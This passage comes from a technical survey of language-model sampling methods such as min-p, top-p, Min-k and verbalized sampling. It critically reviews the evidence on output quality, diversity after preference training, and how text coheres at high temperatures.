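Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, object to top-nσ because σ is calculated over the whole vocabulary, most of which is irrelevant to the current choice. The worked example supports their objection. At T = 1, σ is 0.55, and n = 1 keeps only A. Splitting the same tail into 4,000 tokens with probability 0.00001 each would reduce σ to 0.23 without changing A or B.

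Their own rule looks for a cliff near the top of the list. It sorts the logits and gives each position $i$ a score

$$w_i = \frac{z_{(i)} - z_{(i+1)}}{z_{(1)} - z_{(V)}}\cdot\frac{1}{i}$$

where $z_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th largest logit and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. Min-k cuts after the position with the highest score. In the worked example the drop from A to B scores 0.30 and the drop from B to the tail scores 0.35, so the rule keeps A and B. Temperature divides the top and bottom of the fraction equally, which leaves the scores unchanged.

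The weight $1/i$ heavily favours early cuts. If A had a probability of 0.92 and B 0.04, Min-k would keep only A. It can also keep only one token when many continuations would be good. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a model continues "The battle that ensued" with "was" at 70.3%, "lasted" at 9.5%, "between" at 6.2%, "left" at 4.5% and "would" at 3.2%. The drop after "was" scores highest, so Min-k would keep only "was" in a piece of fantasy fiction. A fallback guarantees at least $3/(z_{(1)} - z_{(V)})$ tokens, rounded down, but this exceeds one only if the most probable token in the vocabulary is less than about 4.5 times as probable as the least probable, which would almost never happen in a trained model. Ding and colleagues found that removing the fallback did not affect results on reasoning tasks.

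Keeping the same set of tokens at every temperature is also not enough for good text at high temperatures. Top-k does this, yet in Ding and colleagues' mathematics tests it collapsed at T = 10 along with top-p and min-p, while top-nσ and Min-k held up. At T = 10 a sampler picks almost evenly among the remaining tokens, so all of them have to be good. This is easier for a rule that often leaves only one token. Some of Min-k's stability may therefore come from greedy decoding, and the accuracy scores alone can't rule that out.

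### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p, besides tolerating high temperatures, is better than top-p in both quality and diversity. They cited human ratings, benchmarks, a language model acting as judge, and wide adoption. ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, chose the paper for an oral presentation. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined all four kinds of evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and concluded that none supported the claim of better quality and diversity.

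In the human study, 54 people rated stories by Llama 3 70B for quality and diversity on scales from 1 to 10. The stories were sampled at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3, each with a "low diversity" and a "high diversity" setting. The original paper reported that min-p scored higher than top-p "across all settings", with a single significance test on the pooled scores. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the paper had left out the ratings for plain sampling, a third of the data, and that the pooled result relied on the low-diversity setting. In that setting, top-p used p = 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding, and its stories scored about 2 for diversity, against 6 to 8 for min-p.

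Scores were much closer in the high-diversity setting. At T = 1, mean quality was 8.02 for min-p, 7.67 for top-p and 7.96 for plain sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 tests of whether min-p beat another method. Five were significant at the 5% level, but after correction for multiple tests, only min-p's advantage in quality over plain sampling at T = 3 remained significant. They also read the participants' comments and counted more people who preferred plain sampling than min-p.

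Even the corrected analysis may overstate the evidence, because every participant read the same three stories for each combination of sampler and settings. The fifty-four ratings are good evidence about those stories, but three stories are too small a sample to show much about a sampler.

Nguyen and colleagues added the missing scores and ran a second study with full-length stories, more common top-p settings and an instruction to penalise incoherence. They also changed the engine after finding that the first, Hugging Face's Transformers library, applied temperature after truncation. They said this was why the samplers had looked so alike.

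The order can't be the whole reason. Plain sampling doesn't truncate, so the order can't affect it, yet its quality score at T = 2 fell from about 7.8 in the first study to about 1.2 in the second. The new instruction may explain part of that drop. The first engine may also have applied an unreported cut-off, since the passage that Nguyen and colleagues print from plain sampling at T = 3 is broken but recognisable English.

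| Second study, mean quality | Plain | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.1 | Plain (second sample) | Top-p 0.95 | Min-p 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 7.43 | 6.67 | 7.57 | 7.20 | 7.20 | 7.33 |
| T = 2 | 1.03 | 7.37 | 7.50 | 1.30 | 1.37 | 6.03 |
| T = 3 | 1.03 | 1.23 | 5.80 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.27 |

These scores fit the arithmetic of min-p. At T = 3, min-p 0.1 admits tokens with at least a thousandth of the top token's original probability, and the stories remain readable. Min-p 0.05 admits tokens with at least an eight-thousandth, and the stories become unreadable. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that min-p has a clear lead only at settings where it scores worse than it could at a milder one, so a user who wants good stories could just lower the temperature.

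That reply would fail if the higher temperature increased diversity, but the two papers give different diversity scores for min-p 0.05 at T = 2. Nguyen and colleagues print 7.80, the highest in the study. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate 5.80 from the published data, which is below the 6.63 that the same sampler scored at T = 1. If 5.80 is correct, raising the temperature gained min-p very little diversity in the second study. The clearest gain with little loss of quality was for min-p 0.1 between T = 1 and T = 2, where diversity rose from 6.97 to 7.10 and quality fell from 7.57 to 7.50. Both changes are well within the margin of error.

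Nguyen and colleagues and Schaeffer and colleagues disagree about what to hold equal when comparing samplers on benchmarks. Nguyen and colleagues compared them at fixed temperatures. On grade-school mathematics at T = 1.5, their Mistral 7B model solved 18% of the problems with min-p and under 1% with top-p. Schaeffer and colleagues compared the best score each sampler reached with the same number of tuning attempts. More attempts inflate the best score because the highest of many noisy scores is high partly by luck. If ten settings are equally good and each measured score has a random error of one point, the best of the ten will look about 1.5 points better than it is, and the best of two about 0.6.

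They ran the GSM8K mathematics benchmark on nine models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, with six settings each for top-k, top-p and min-p. For each sampler, they then drew between 1 and 100 configurations at random, recorded the best score, and averaged over 150 repetitions. Min-p did about as well as the others. Nguyen and colleagues objected to the prompt format. In a rerun with the standard format, min-p came out ahead on "2 of 12" models, though that total doesn't obviously match the nine listed. The work took around 6,000 hours on A100 graphics processors.

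Nguyen and colleagues defend comparing samplers at fixed temperatures, arguing that users commonly pick a temperature and keep it. Both results can be right. Most models in the sweep scored best at low temperatures, where truncation has little effect, so comparing best scores hardly tests the conditions min-p was designed for. But min-p's performance at T = 1.5 matters only to users who have a reason to sample at that temperature. One such reason is diversity, and the most direct evidence on it is Nguyen and colleagues' own plot of accuracy against the diversity of correct solutions, in which min-p came out ahead of top-p across 20 configurations per sampler. The plot covers only one 7-billion-parameter model and one benchmark.

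The language-model judge adds little evidence for min-p. GPT-4 Turbo compared creative writing from each sampler with writing from plain sampling at T = 1. Min-p's highest win rate was 56.5%, at T = 1.5, but the same configuration with another random seed gave 52.9%, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that, at T = 1, the min-p paper had reported the higher of two scores for min-p and the lower of two for top-p. The min-p authors withdrew a claim that 54,000 code repositories used min-p, which came from a search with many false positives. They now cite the popularity of the frameworks that include min-p, which shows that it is available but not how many people use it.

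Schaeffer and colleagues think all samplers perform roughly alike after equal tuning, though they say this needs more research. They also acknowledge weak evidence that min-p helps at high temperatures. The arithmetic predicts this benefit when min-p is compared with top-p applied after temperature. There is no good evidence for the broader claim that min-p gives better or more varied text than a well-chosen ordinary setting.

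### Why samplers write different texts and score alike

Khanbayov and Kurban explain why disputes like this one are so hard to settle. Nearly every truncation rule ranks tokens by probability and keeps only the most probable ones, so for any two such rules at the same step, one kept set must contain the other. They checked almost a billion logged cut-offs and found no exceptions among these rules. The result does not apply to locally typical sampling, which ranks tokens differently.

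Nesting makes the distance between two samplers easy to calculate. Call the retained masses $Z_{\text{narrow}}$ and $Z_{\text{wide}}$. The two samplers agree on the ratios between the tokens they share, so they differ only because the wider one sometimes draws a token that the narrower one has discarded. The probability of that is

$$\frac{Z_{\text{wide}} - Z_{\text{narrow}}}{Z_{\text{wide}}} \;=\; 1 - \frac{Z_{\text{narrow}}}{Z_{\text{wide}}}$$

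This is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two samplers give to any event at that step. In the worked example at T = 1, min-p 0.05 and top-p 0.95 both keep A and B, so the distance is zero. After the temperature is raised to T = 1.5, min-p keeps 0.558 of the probability and top-p keeps 0.951, so the distance is 0.41.

The same reasoning gives a way to run two samplers side by side. Draw a token from the wider one. If the narrower one also allows it, both write it. If not, the narrower one draws again from its own set, and from then on the two texts go separate ways. Each text on its own is a fair sample from its sampler. The probability that the texts have parted within $L$ tokens is

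$$\mathrm{Sep}_L = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{L} \frac{Z_{\text{narrow},t}}{Z_{\text{wide},t}}\right]$$

where the average runs over texts written by whichever sampler is narrower at each step. It is also a ceiling on the difference in accuracy, because texts that never part receive the same mark.

Small distances compound quickly, so a constant distance of 0.5% per token would make 72% of paired texts diverge within 256 tokens. For min-p 0.05 and top-p 0.95 on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, the formula gave 72% on grade-school mathematics, and 73% of pairs actually diverged. By 1,024 tokens the figure was about 94%. To keep it under 10% at that length, the two retained masses would have to agree to about one part in 10,000 at every step. Matching only the *average* retained mass doesn't achieve this, and more than 99% of pairs matched that way still diverged.

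Accuracy differed little between samplers. At 256 tokens, min-p and top-p differed by 1.7 points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 3.4. Top-k 10 and top-p 0.70 produced different texts in 99% of cases, but their accuracy differed by 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. Across eight pairs of samplers, no accuracy gap exceeded 2.4% of its ceiling.

The two findings are compatible because a grader looks at the answer and $\mathrm{Sep}_L$ counts any difference in wording. In one example, the samplers chose different words at the ninth token and both reached the correct answer, 160. After a fork, each text continues under much the same probabilities, so each has about the same chance of ending well. Sometimes only one is right, but it is not always the same sampler's, and over many problems these cases largely cancel out. (Some of the forks came after the model had already given its answer,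 because none of these grade-school runs stopped before the length limit.)

A small difference in accuracy is therefore hard to detect. Running the samplers side by side helps, and cut the variance of the measured difference by a factor of 1.2 to 3.8 compared with giving both samplers the same prompts independently. (A larger reduction on one benchmark was not statistically significant.) Khanbayov and Kurban's estimates of the number of prompts needed to detect a one-point gap fit the standard formula

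$$N \approx \frac{7.85\,(\tau^2 + \sigma^2/k)}{0.01^2}$$

Here $k$ is the number of samples per prompt, $\sigma^2$ is the variance between repeated samples on one prompt, $\tau^2$ is the variance between prompts, and 7.85 is the usual constant for a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For min-p against top-p, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.08 and $\tau^2$ is indistinguishable from zero, so the test needs about 6,300 prompts with one sample each.

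| Benchmark | Prompts available | Samples per prompt for a one-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 8 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 32 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 32 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | about 210 |

All four rows use the variance measured on GSM8K with five samples per prompt, so most of the table is extrapolation. If $\tau^2$ is at the top of its confidence interval, at least about 73 prompts are needed, however many samples are drawn from each. In that case 32 samples per prompt would not be enough for GPQA-Diamond, and no number would be enough for AIME 2025, a mathematics competition exam with 30 problems. The experiments used only T = 1, short-answer questions and prompts without chat formatting, so they provide little evidence about stories or ordinary use of an assistant.

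The formula still helps in reading the min-p results, because the number of prompts needed falls with the square of the gap. A ten-point gap needs only about a hundredth as many prompts as a one-point gap. On GSM8K, a gap like the one between 18% and under 1% at T = 1.5 is easy to detect. On the 448 graduate-level science questions of GPQA, Nguyen and colleagues report that Mistral 7B at T = 0.7 scored 29.18% with min-p and 29.02% with top-p, a difference of less than one question.

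### Words that people choose and samplers discard

Some critics compare truncation with human writing instead of with other samplers. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garces Arias, Sapargali and colleagues, 2026) objects in its subtitle that decoding strategies "systematically exclude human-like token choices".

Truncation excludes some human text even when the model is perfect. If the model's probabilities matched human usage exactly and top-p kept 95% of the probability at every step, a person's next token would fall outside the kept set 5% of the time. The chance that a 200-token human passage contained no excluded token would be $0.95^{200}$, or about 1 in 28,500. Top-p often keeps more than p, but even at 99% per step, only 13% of these passages would contain no excluded token, and the sampler could never produce the rest.

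Removing the cut-off wouldn't necessarily make the output more human. A person uses a rare word because it suits the sentence, while a sampler draws from the tail at random, including tokens that have some probability only because training discourages assigning zero to any token. In Holtzman and colleagues' GPT-2 tests, plain sampling produced text that was much less probable than human writing. The objection is stronger against strict rules. When the top token has a probability of 0.5, min-p 0.05 excludes every token below 2.5%, however many there are and however well they would fit.

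## How much variety sampling can restore after preference training

At T = 1, top-p and top-k cut off the tail of the distribution, which never raises the entropy of a step. Loosening them can therefore at most restore the aligned model's own distribution. If a user keeps getting the same joke and raises top-p from 0.9 to 1.0, each step can regain only the variety that preference training left in the model. Getting more variety than that requires a temperature above 1, usually with a cutoff to exclude nonsensical tokens, or a change to something other than the sampler settings.

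### How narrow aligned models are

Yang and colleagues define "branching factor" as the effective number of next tokens, averaged over an answer. They sampled 50 answers per prompt from base and aligned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, at T = 1 with top-p 0.9. The gap between the versions was widest at the start of an answer, where alignment could cut the branching factor from 12 to 1.2. If those values held for five tokens, the base model would have about 250,000 effective openings and the aligned model about 2.5.

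The average of 1.2 must come from a mixture of steps with one surviving token and steps with several, such as nine forced steps for every one with about six options ($1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$). A step that gives one token 95.5% and another 4.5% has 1.2 effective choices before truncation, but top-p 0.9 removes the second token, so these measurements would count the step as having one.

At the forced steps, top-p 0.9 always picks the top token and top-p 1.0 picks it at least 90% of the time, so the two settings behave almost alike. Over a long text, though, these small differences make the wording diverge, as in Khanbayov and Kurban's paired texts.

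Yang and colleagues also varied the settings on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, with the models reasoning step by step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | T = 0.6, top-p 0.9 | T = 1, top-p 0.9 | T = 1, top-p 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, aligned | 78.5 | 77.5 | 75.9 |
| Llama-3-70B, base | 78.0 | 72.0 | 63.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, aligned | 63.0 | 57.5 | 50.5 |
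| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 54.0 | 47.0 | 37.0 |

At T = 1, removing the top-p cut lowered the aligned 70-billion-parameter model's score by 1.6 points and its base version's by 8.5. Yang and colleagues conclude that decoding settings have little effect on aligned models, typically less than 10%. That fits the large model, but the aligned 8-billion-parameter model lost a fifth of its score between the first column and the last. The branching factor may also not fully explain why the 70B models differ so much in sensitivity, since on the same questions at T = 0.6 it was 1.28 for the aligned model and 1.31 for the base model. Accuracy is also an indirect sign of variety, since many differently worded answers can be correct.

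Instruction tuning also narrows a model's output, so RLHF alone is probably not responsible for the sameness of an assistant's responses. Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor on story writing at intermediate stages of OLMo 2, an open model family. In the 7-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for instruction tuning. In a third pipeline, instruction tuning reduced it from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO or PPO (a reinforcement-learning algorithm often used for RLHF) then lowered it only to 2.17.

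*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares the effects of training and sampler settings on diversity. On a measure based on sentence embeddings, diversity was 62% lower in a version fine-tuned on example answers than in the base model. Moving the base model from T = 1 with top-p 0.7 to T = 0.6 with top-p 0.95 lowered it by 11%. Neither setting goes above T = 1, so the comparison doesn't show how much diversity a high temperature could restore, but it does suggest that ordinary sampler adjustments have a small effect compared with training.

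### Different words for the same idea

Whether a sampler has restored variety depends on whether variety means different wording or different ideas. Fifty metaphors about time can differ in every sentence and still all compare time to a river. Counting distinct word sequences measures variety in wording. Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes from each text, capture meaning more closely, but two texts can also have similar embeddings because they share a topic or style. To count distinct ideas, a person or a model has to label the ideas in each text.

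Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, used embeddings. They took 100 open-ended prompts based on real user requests and collected 50 answers to each from every model, reporting on 25 models in detail. Similarity runs up to 1, for texts whose embeddings point in the same direction. At T = 1 with top-p 0.9, the average similarity between a model's answers to one prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. They then tried min-p 0.1 at T = 2, a setting intended to increase diversity, and 61.2% were still above 0.8. (They describe the second figure as a share of answer pairs, although their chart appears to count prompts, as in the first run.)

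The hotter setting made answers less alike, but most were still similar by this standard. How bad that is depends on how similar two answers with different ideas would be. Jiang and colleagues gave a reference value of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated prompts, but noted that this was not a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) computed a closer baseline. They grouped answers to the same prompt by idea, once by clustering embeddings and once with a language model that read the text, then compared answers from different groups. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8.

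So a river metaphor and a thief metaphor can count as "similar" just because both are short, literary answers about time. Some convergence remains after this correction, since Jiang and colleagues' figure of 61.2% is still two to three times as high. If that figure counts prompts rather than pairs, the ratio is only a rough guide.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors on 12 topics, sampling at T = 1 with top-p 0.9. Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, which gives no sign that newer models have become more varied. For the topic of time, they had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. Among the 617 answers that used a single metaphor, the effective number of ideas across all 15 models was 1.86.

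People have also compared time to a river since antiquity. Without human answers to the same prompt, nobody can say how much of the concentration comes from the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but suspected that most of the submissions were machine-written.

Sampler settings seem to affect wording more than meaning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampling the base model at the lower temperature reduced a count of distinct word sequences by 18%, embedding diversity by 11%, and a measure based on whether answers imply or contradict each other by only 3%. The three scales are not strictly comparable, so this order is suggestive at best, but we would expect it if most of the alternatives available during sampling are different ways of saying the same thing.

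### Counting only the good answers

The first controlled evidence that RLHF reduces variety came in 2023, when Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned small models (7 billion parameters) to summarise text and found that PPO reduced diversity in both wording and embeddings. Shypula, Li and colleagues describe that experiment in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) and object to measuring diversity without regard to quality, since random tokens are extremely diverse but useless.

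They propose counting the distinct answers that are good enough to use, as a share of all answers drawn. To do this without a judge, they wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks, each specifying a function's input but leaving open what the function should do. They drew 32 programs per task from base, instruction-tuned and preference-trained models built on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. A program was valid if it ran without error on every test input and returned something. Two programs counted as the same if they returned the same outputs.

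Preference-trained models were 2.29 standard deviations less diverse than base models when diversity was measured with embeddings, but 1.29 standard deviations more diverse when it was measured among usable programs. On the second measure, they were also more diverse than instruction-tuned models. The pattern held for 100 story prompts, where a language model judged both quality and similarity.

Both findings can be true at once. Suppose two models each make 32 attempts at a program. One writes 12 valid programs, 11 of them distinct, and the other writes 28, 18 of them distinct. The second model produces many more duplicates but also more distinct valid programs. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in their own data. Among valid programs, the preference-trained models produced more duplicates, but their higher rate of valid programs more than offset the duplication.

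This is a good argument for anyone who draws a fixed number of answers and has no way to filter them. It is weaker for someone who can easily test answers, because the first model repeats itself less and might well overtake the second if more answers are drawn from it. The test of validity was also weak, since a program only had to run. And the pairwise score that the team adopted, as printed, gives full credit to a pair with one working and one broken program, which inflates the scores of models that fail often. This flaw probably biases the results against the team's conclusion, because base models fail the most.

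Shypula and colleagues varied the temperature on three Llama 3.1 models and found that diversity among usable programs fell at both extremes. At low temperatures the models repeated themselves, and at high temperatures they wrote programs that didn't run. The temperature that gives the most usable variety is somewhere in between, and choosing it by a diversity score that ignores quality will always set it too high.

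### What a temperature above 1 brings back

One theory of why preference training reduces variety makes raising the temperature seem like the exact remedy. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that the people who compare answers prefer familiar text, even when it is no better. In 6,874 pairs of answers from a preference dataset, with equal correctness ratings within each pair, they found that raters gave higher helpfulness scores to the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability.

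Suppose, then, that the reward is the answer's real merit plus $\alpha$ times its log-probability under the reference model. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum given earlier yields

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\big(r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \alpha/\beta$$

Among equally good answers, training raises each original probability to the power $\gamma$, just as a temperature of $1/\gamma$ would. With invented values of $\alpha$ = 0.5 and $\beta$ = 0.1, $\gamma$ is 6, and a joke that was twice as probable as another becomes 64 times as probable. (The estimate of $\alpha$ from the dataset, 0.57, can't be put into this formula, because the fit used log-probability per token and the formula needs that of the whole answer.)

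Sampling at a temperature of $\gamma$ would undo this sharpening if temperature acted on whole replies, but it acts on one token at a time. In the earlier example, a stock reply has probability 0.25 and 100 open-ended replies share the remaining 0.75. Flattening the distribution over whole replies with T = 1.5 reduces the stock reply to 9%, because each of the 100 alternatives gains on it. Token-by-token sampling at T = 1.5 *raises* it to 32%. The first token has only two options, one for the stock reply and one for all the alternatives, and flattening brings their probabilities closer together regardless of how many replies follow each.

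The formula also compares only equally good answers. A real model can give bad answers too, and a higher temperature makes them more probable along with the neglected good ones. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how much this worsens the output in *Sampling More, Getting Less*. Their opening example is GPT-5.5, which repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. For a task with a known set of valid answers, they define validity as the probability that an answer belongs to the set, and diversity as the effective number of valid answers as a fraction of all valid answers.

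They first consider a model that ranks every valid token above every invalid one, with probabilities that fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next. They prove that even for this model, temperature alone forces a trade-off between validity and variety that gets worse with every additional choice. For example, when the model generates one random digit, a temperature that makes it valid 96% of the time gives about 7.1 effective digits out of 10. For a string of four digits to be valid 96% of the time, each digit must be valid 99% of the time, which requires a lower temperature and leaves 5.6 effective digits at each position. That gives about 1,000 effective strings out of 10,000, so at the same validity, the share of possibilities in use drops from 71% for one digit to 10% for four.

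In this idealised model, truncation solves the problem completely. Top-k with k = 10 removes everything except the digits, so a very high temperature can make them nearly equally likely without letting in other tokens. Real models differ from this one in two ways.

The right cut-off can vary from step to step. Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to name a random US state. The answer can begin in dozens of ways, but after "New" only four names are possible. A sampler given the correct number of tokens to keep at each step reached full validity and full diversity, so the model had ranked the states above everything else. Top-k, top-p and min-p all fell short, even after a search over temperatures and cut-offs, because none of them can keep the correct number of tokens at every step.

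Models also rank some bad tokens above good ones, and no cut-off can fix that. To measure this on open-ended prompts, the team took a partly written answer, tried many next tokens, completed each version greedily, and had another model judge whether the result was acceptable. With Qwen3.5-35B, acceptable tokens appeared far down the ranking, mixed with unacceptable ones. A cut-off strict enough to exclude the bad tokens also excludes many good ones. Larger models did only slightly better.

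The team then compared samplers at their best settings, choosing for each the temperature and cut-off that gave the most diversity while keeping at least 80% of answers valid. For the first two tokens of the answer only, the "oracle" in the table sampled from just the tokens that the judge had accepted. Word overlap is measured by Self-BLEU, which is lower when answers share fewer phrases.

| Sampler | Embedding diversity | Word overlap |
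|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| No cut-off | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Top-p gave no more variety than temperature alone, while top-k and min-p gave somewhat more. The arithmetic predicts this order when temperature is applied before truncation. But each diversity score has a spread of 0.11 to 0.15, so the ranking of the three is far from certain. The oracle's lead is a better reason to think that models have acceptable openings that ordinary samplers rarely produce.

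A model can match the amount of variety in human text without producing the same kind of variety. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that OLMo needed a temperature of about 1.9 to match the entropy of its training text. At that temperature, more of its continuations fell outside the range of real ones, and a second language model assigned them lower probabilities than it assigned the training text.

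### Heating only the safe positions

A single temperature applies to every position in a text, but a solution to a mathematics problem can begin in many ways and usually has only one correct number after an equals sign. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) proposes sampling at a high temperature where changing the token does no harm and decoding greedily elsewhere. Entropy doesn't distinguish these positions, because a model may split its probability between two tokens whether both are acceptable or only one is correct.

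They define the risk of sampling after a partial answer $x$ as

$$\text{risk}(x) = R(x) - \mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\big[R([x,v])\big]$$

where $R(x)$ is 1 if completing $x$ greedily gives the correct final answer and 0 if it doesn't, and $v$ is a sampled next token. If greedy decoding succeeds and the sampler has a 10% chance of picking a number that ruins the solution, the risk is 0.1. In one of their examples, a model is adding up the price of football gear. It reaches the correct total of 115 if it writes that the boots cost 20, and a total of 105 if it starts with 30 instead.

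Calculating this risk during normal use would be slow, because the model would have to finish the answer once for every candidate token. Troshin and colleagues instead calculate it in advance, on correct solutions from greedy decoding, and label each position as risky or safe. They then train a small linear classifier to predict the label from the language model's internal activations. During generation, the classifier's prediction at each step determines whether the model uses greedy decoding or high-temperature sampling with min-p 0.1.

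They tested the method with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of mathematics problems, drawing 25 solutions per problem and measuring diversity among the correct ones. The usual samplers, including top-k, top-p, min-p and epsilon sampling, mostly showed the same tradeoff between diversity and accuracy. Selective sampling did better than min-p on all three sets, by a small margin at temperatures up to 0.5 and a larger one above that. The classifier chose greedy decoding more often on harder problems and at higher temperatures.

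The gain is in wording, because the diversity measure was the share of distinct word sequences. Five phrasings of a correct solution score well even if they all use the same method. Training the classifier also requires answers that a program can check, so it can't be trained on stories or most of the requests where people complain about sameness.

Yang and colleagues give similar advice for a different reason. The branching factor tends to fall as an answer gets longer, so they recommend branching early, while several continuations are still plausible. As support, they cut off answers from a reasoning model at the 25th or the 200th token, sampled new endings, and found that accuracy fell sharply, especially after the later cut. This result is hard to interpret because, if the same sampler produces both the beginning and the new ending, the combined text is just another ordinary sample, and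 its expected accuracy should not change. The drop must come from how they selected the answers or from a difference in settings.

### Asking for several answers

Changing the prompt changes the distribution that the sampler draws from, so it can produce variety that no sampler setting would produce from the original prompt. Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, prompts the model for several answers in a single reply, each with a stated probability, for example five jokes about coffee. They argue that if preference training has made one joke the typical reply to "tell me a joke", the typical reply to a request for a *distribution* of jokes should resemble the range that the base model learned. It might also work for a simpler reason, which is that a model writing the fifth joke can draw on the first four, whereas five separate requests all start from the same prompt.

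They tested it on models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In creative writing, it raised semantic diversity, which measures variety in meaning rather than wording, to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of a direct request, and it recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Larger models gained more. Asking for answers with a stated probability below a threshold such as 0.10 increased diversity further.

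Asking for probabilities may not be what makes verbalized sampling increase variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with a plain request to list all the answers, on questions with many correct answers. After 100 answers, GPT-4o had covered 92.8% of the correct answers with the plain request and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92.4% with the plain request and 93.8% with probabilities. Zhang and colleagues report an advantage over plain lists in creative writing, so asking for probabilities may matter more there.

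Stated probabilities are more clearly useful when the distribution itself is the goal, as in simulating a survey. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compares a model's stated distribution over travel destinations with its answers to 300 separate requests for a single destination. The answers were concentrated on very few places at both T = 0.2 and T = 1, and raising the temperature barely changed their distance from the stated distribution, which went from 0.64 to 0.61. A stated distribution can be varied and still be wrong. *BehaviorBench* (2026) checks against human data and finds on nine tasks that stated distributions tend to be closer to the human ones than distributions built from repeated sampling.

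A user can combine a prompt of this kind with any temperature, top-p or min-p setting, and the gains from the two can add up. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which models did their intermediate reasoning in languages other than English. Mixing languages across 15 samples at T = 1 gave about as much diversity as reasoning only in English did at T = 2, and raising the temperature increased diversity further.

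Even small changes to a prompt's wording can increase diversity, at least as measured by embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues gave their 15 models five rewordings of the metaphor prompt at the same temperature and top-p. The most effective rewording described the model as a poet known for startling imagery. It raised diversity within a model by 66%, measured by how many independent directions the embeddings vary in. A language model also labelled the ideas, and the most common one fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers it could classify. However, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be due to chance, and the share of answers it could not classify roughly doubled. Some of those answers may have contained new ideas that did not fit a label, and others may have had no clear idea.

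## When truncation keeps high-temperature text coherent and accurate

Raising the temperature for variety only helps if the answer stays readable. Long answers are most at risk, because each additional token is another chance to sample a bad one.

### How a long answer falls apart

Suppose the tail holds 1% of the probability at every step. The chance of drawing no tail token in 200 steps is $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$, so about 87% of 200-token answers contain at least one. Among 1,000-token answers, about one in 23,000 contains none.

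A higher temperature makes that 1% much larger. If one token has a probability of 0.99 at T = 1 and 10,000 tail tokens share the remaining 0.01 equally, the tail's total rises to about 20% at T = 1.3 and about 50% at T = 1.5. At T = 0.7 it falls to 0.003%, and 99.5% of 200-token answers made of such steps would contain no tail token.

If each step has a 1% chance of producing a stray token, a 200-token answer has two on average. A reader could probably work around two, but each stray token takes the text further from anything the model saw in training, which makes another bad token more likely. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe the failure of long outputs as a build-up of small sampling errors from which the model eventually can't recover.

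A rough model shows why the collapse can be sudden. Suppose each tail token leads, on average, to $m$ more. Two initial tail tokens then grow to an average total of $2/(1-m)$, which is 4 for $m$ = 0.5 and 20 for $m$ = 0.9. Once $m$ reaches 1, tail tokens keep producing more until the text hits its length limit. If a higher temperature raises both $m$ and the number of initial tail tokens, a language model could seem almost unaffected at one temperature and produce noise at a slightly higher one.

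### Where the collapse begins

La Rosa's tests of the order of temperature and truncation were part of a larger study of when truncation improves accuracy. Thirteen open-weight, instruction-tuned models answered 50 questions from GSM8K and 50 from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice benchmark. Each model answered every question three times under plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Answers were cut off at 512 tokens on GSM8K and 1,024 on MMLU-Pro.

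When temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, and the other seven lost at most 10. The table shows the six models with the larger losses.

| Model | Correct, T = 0.7 | Correct, T = 1.0 | Correct, T = 1.3 | Hit the token limit, T = 0.7 | Hit the token limit, T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 11% | 86% |
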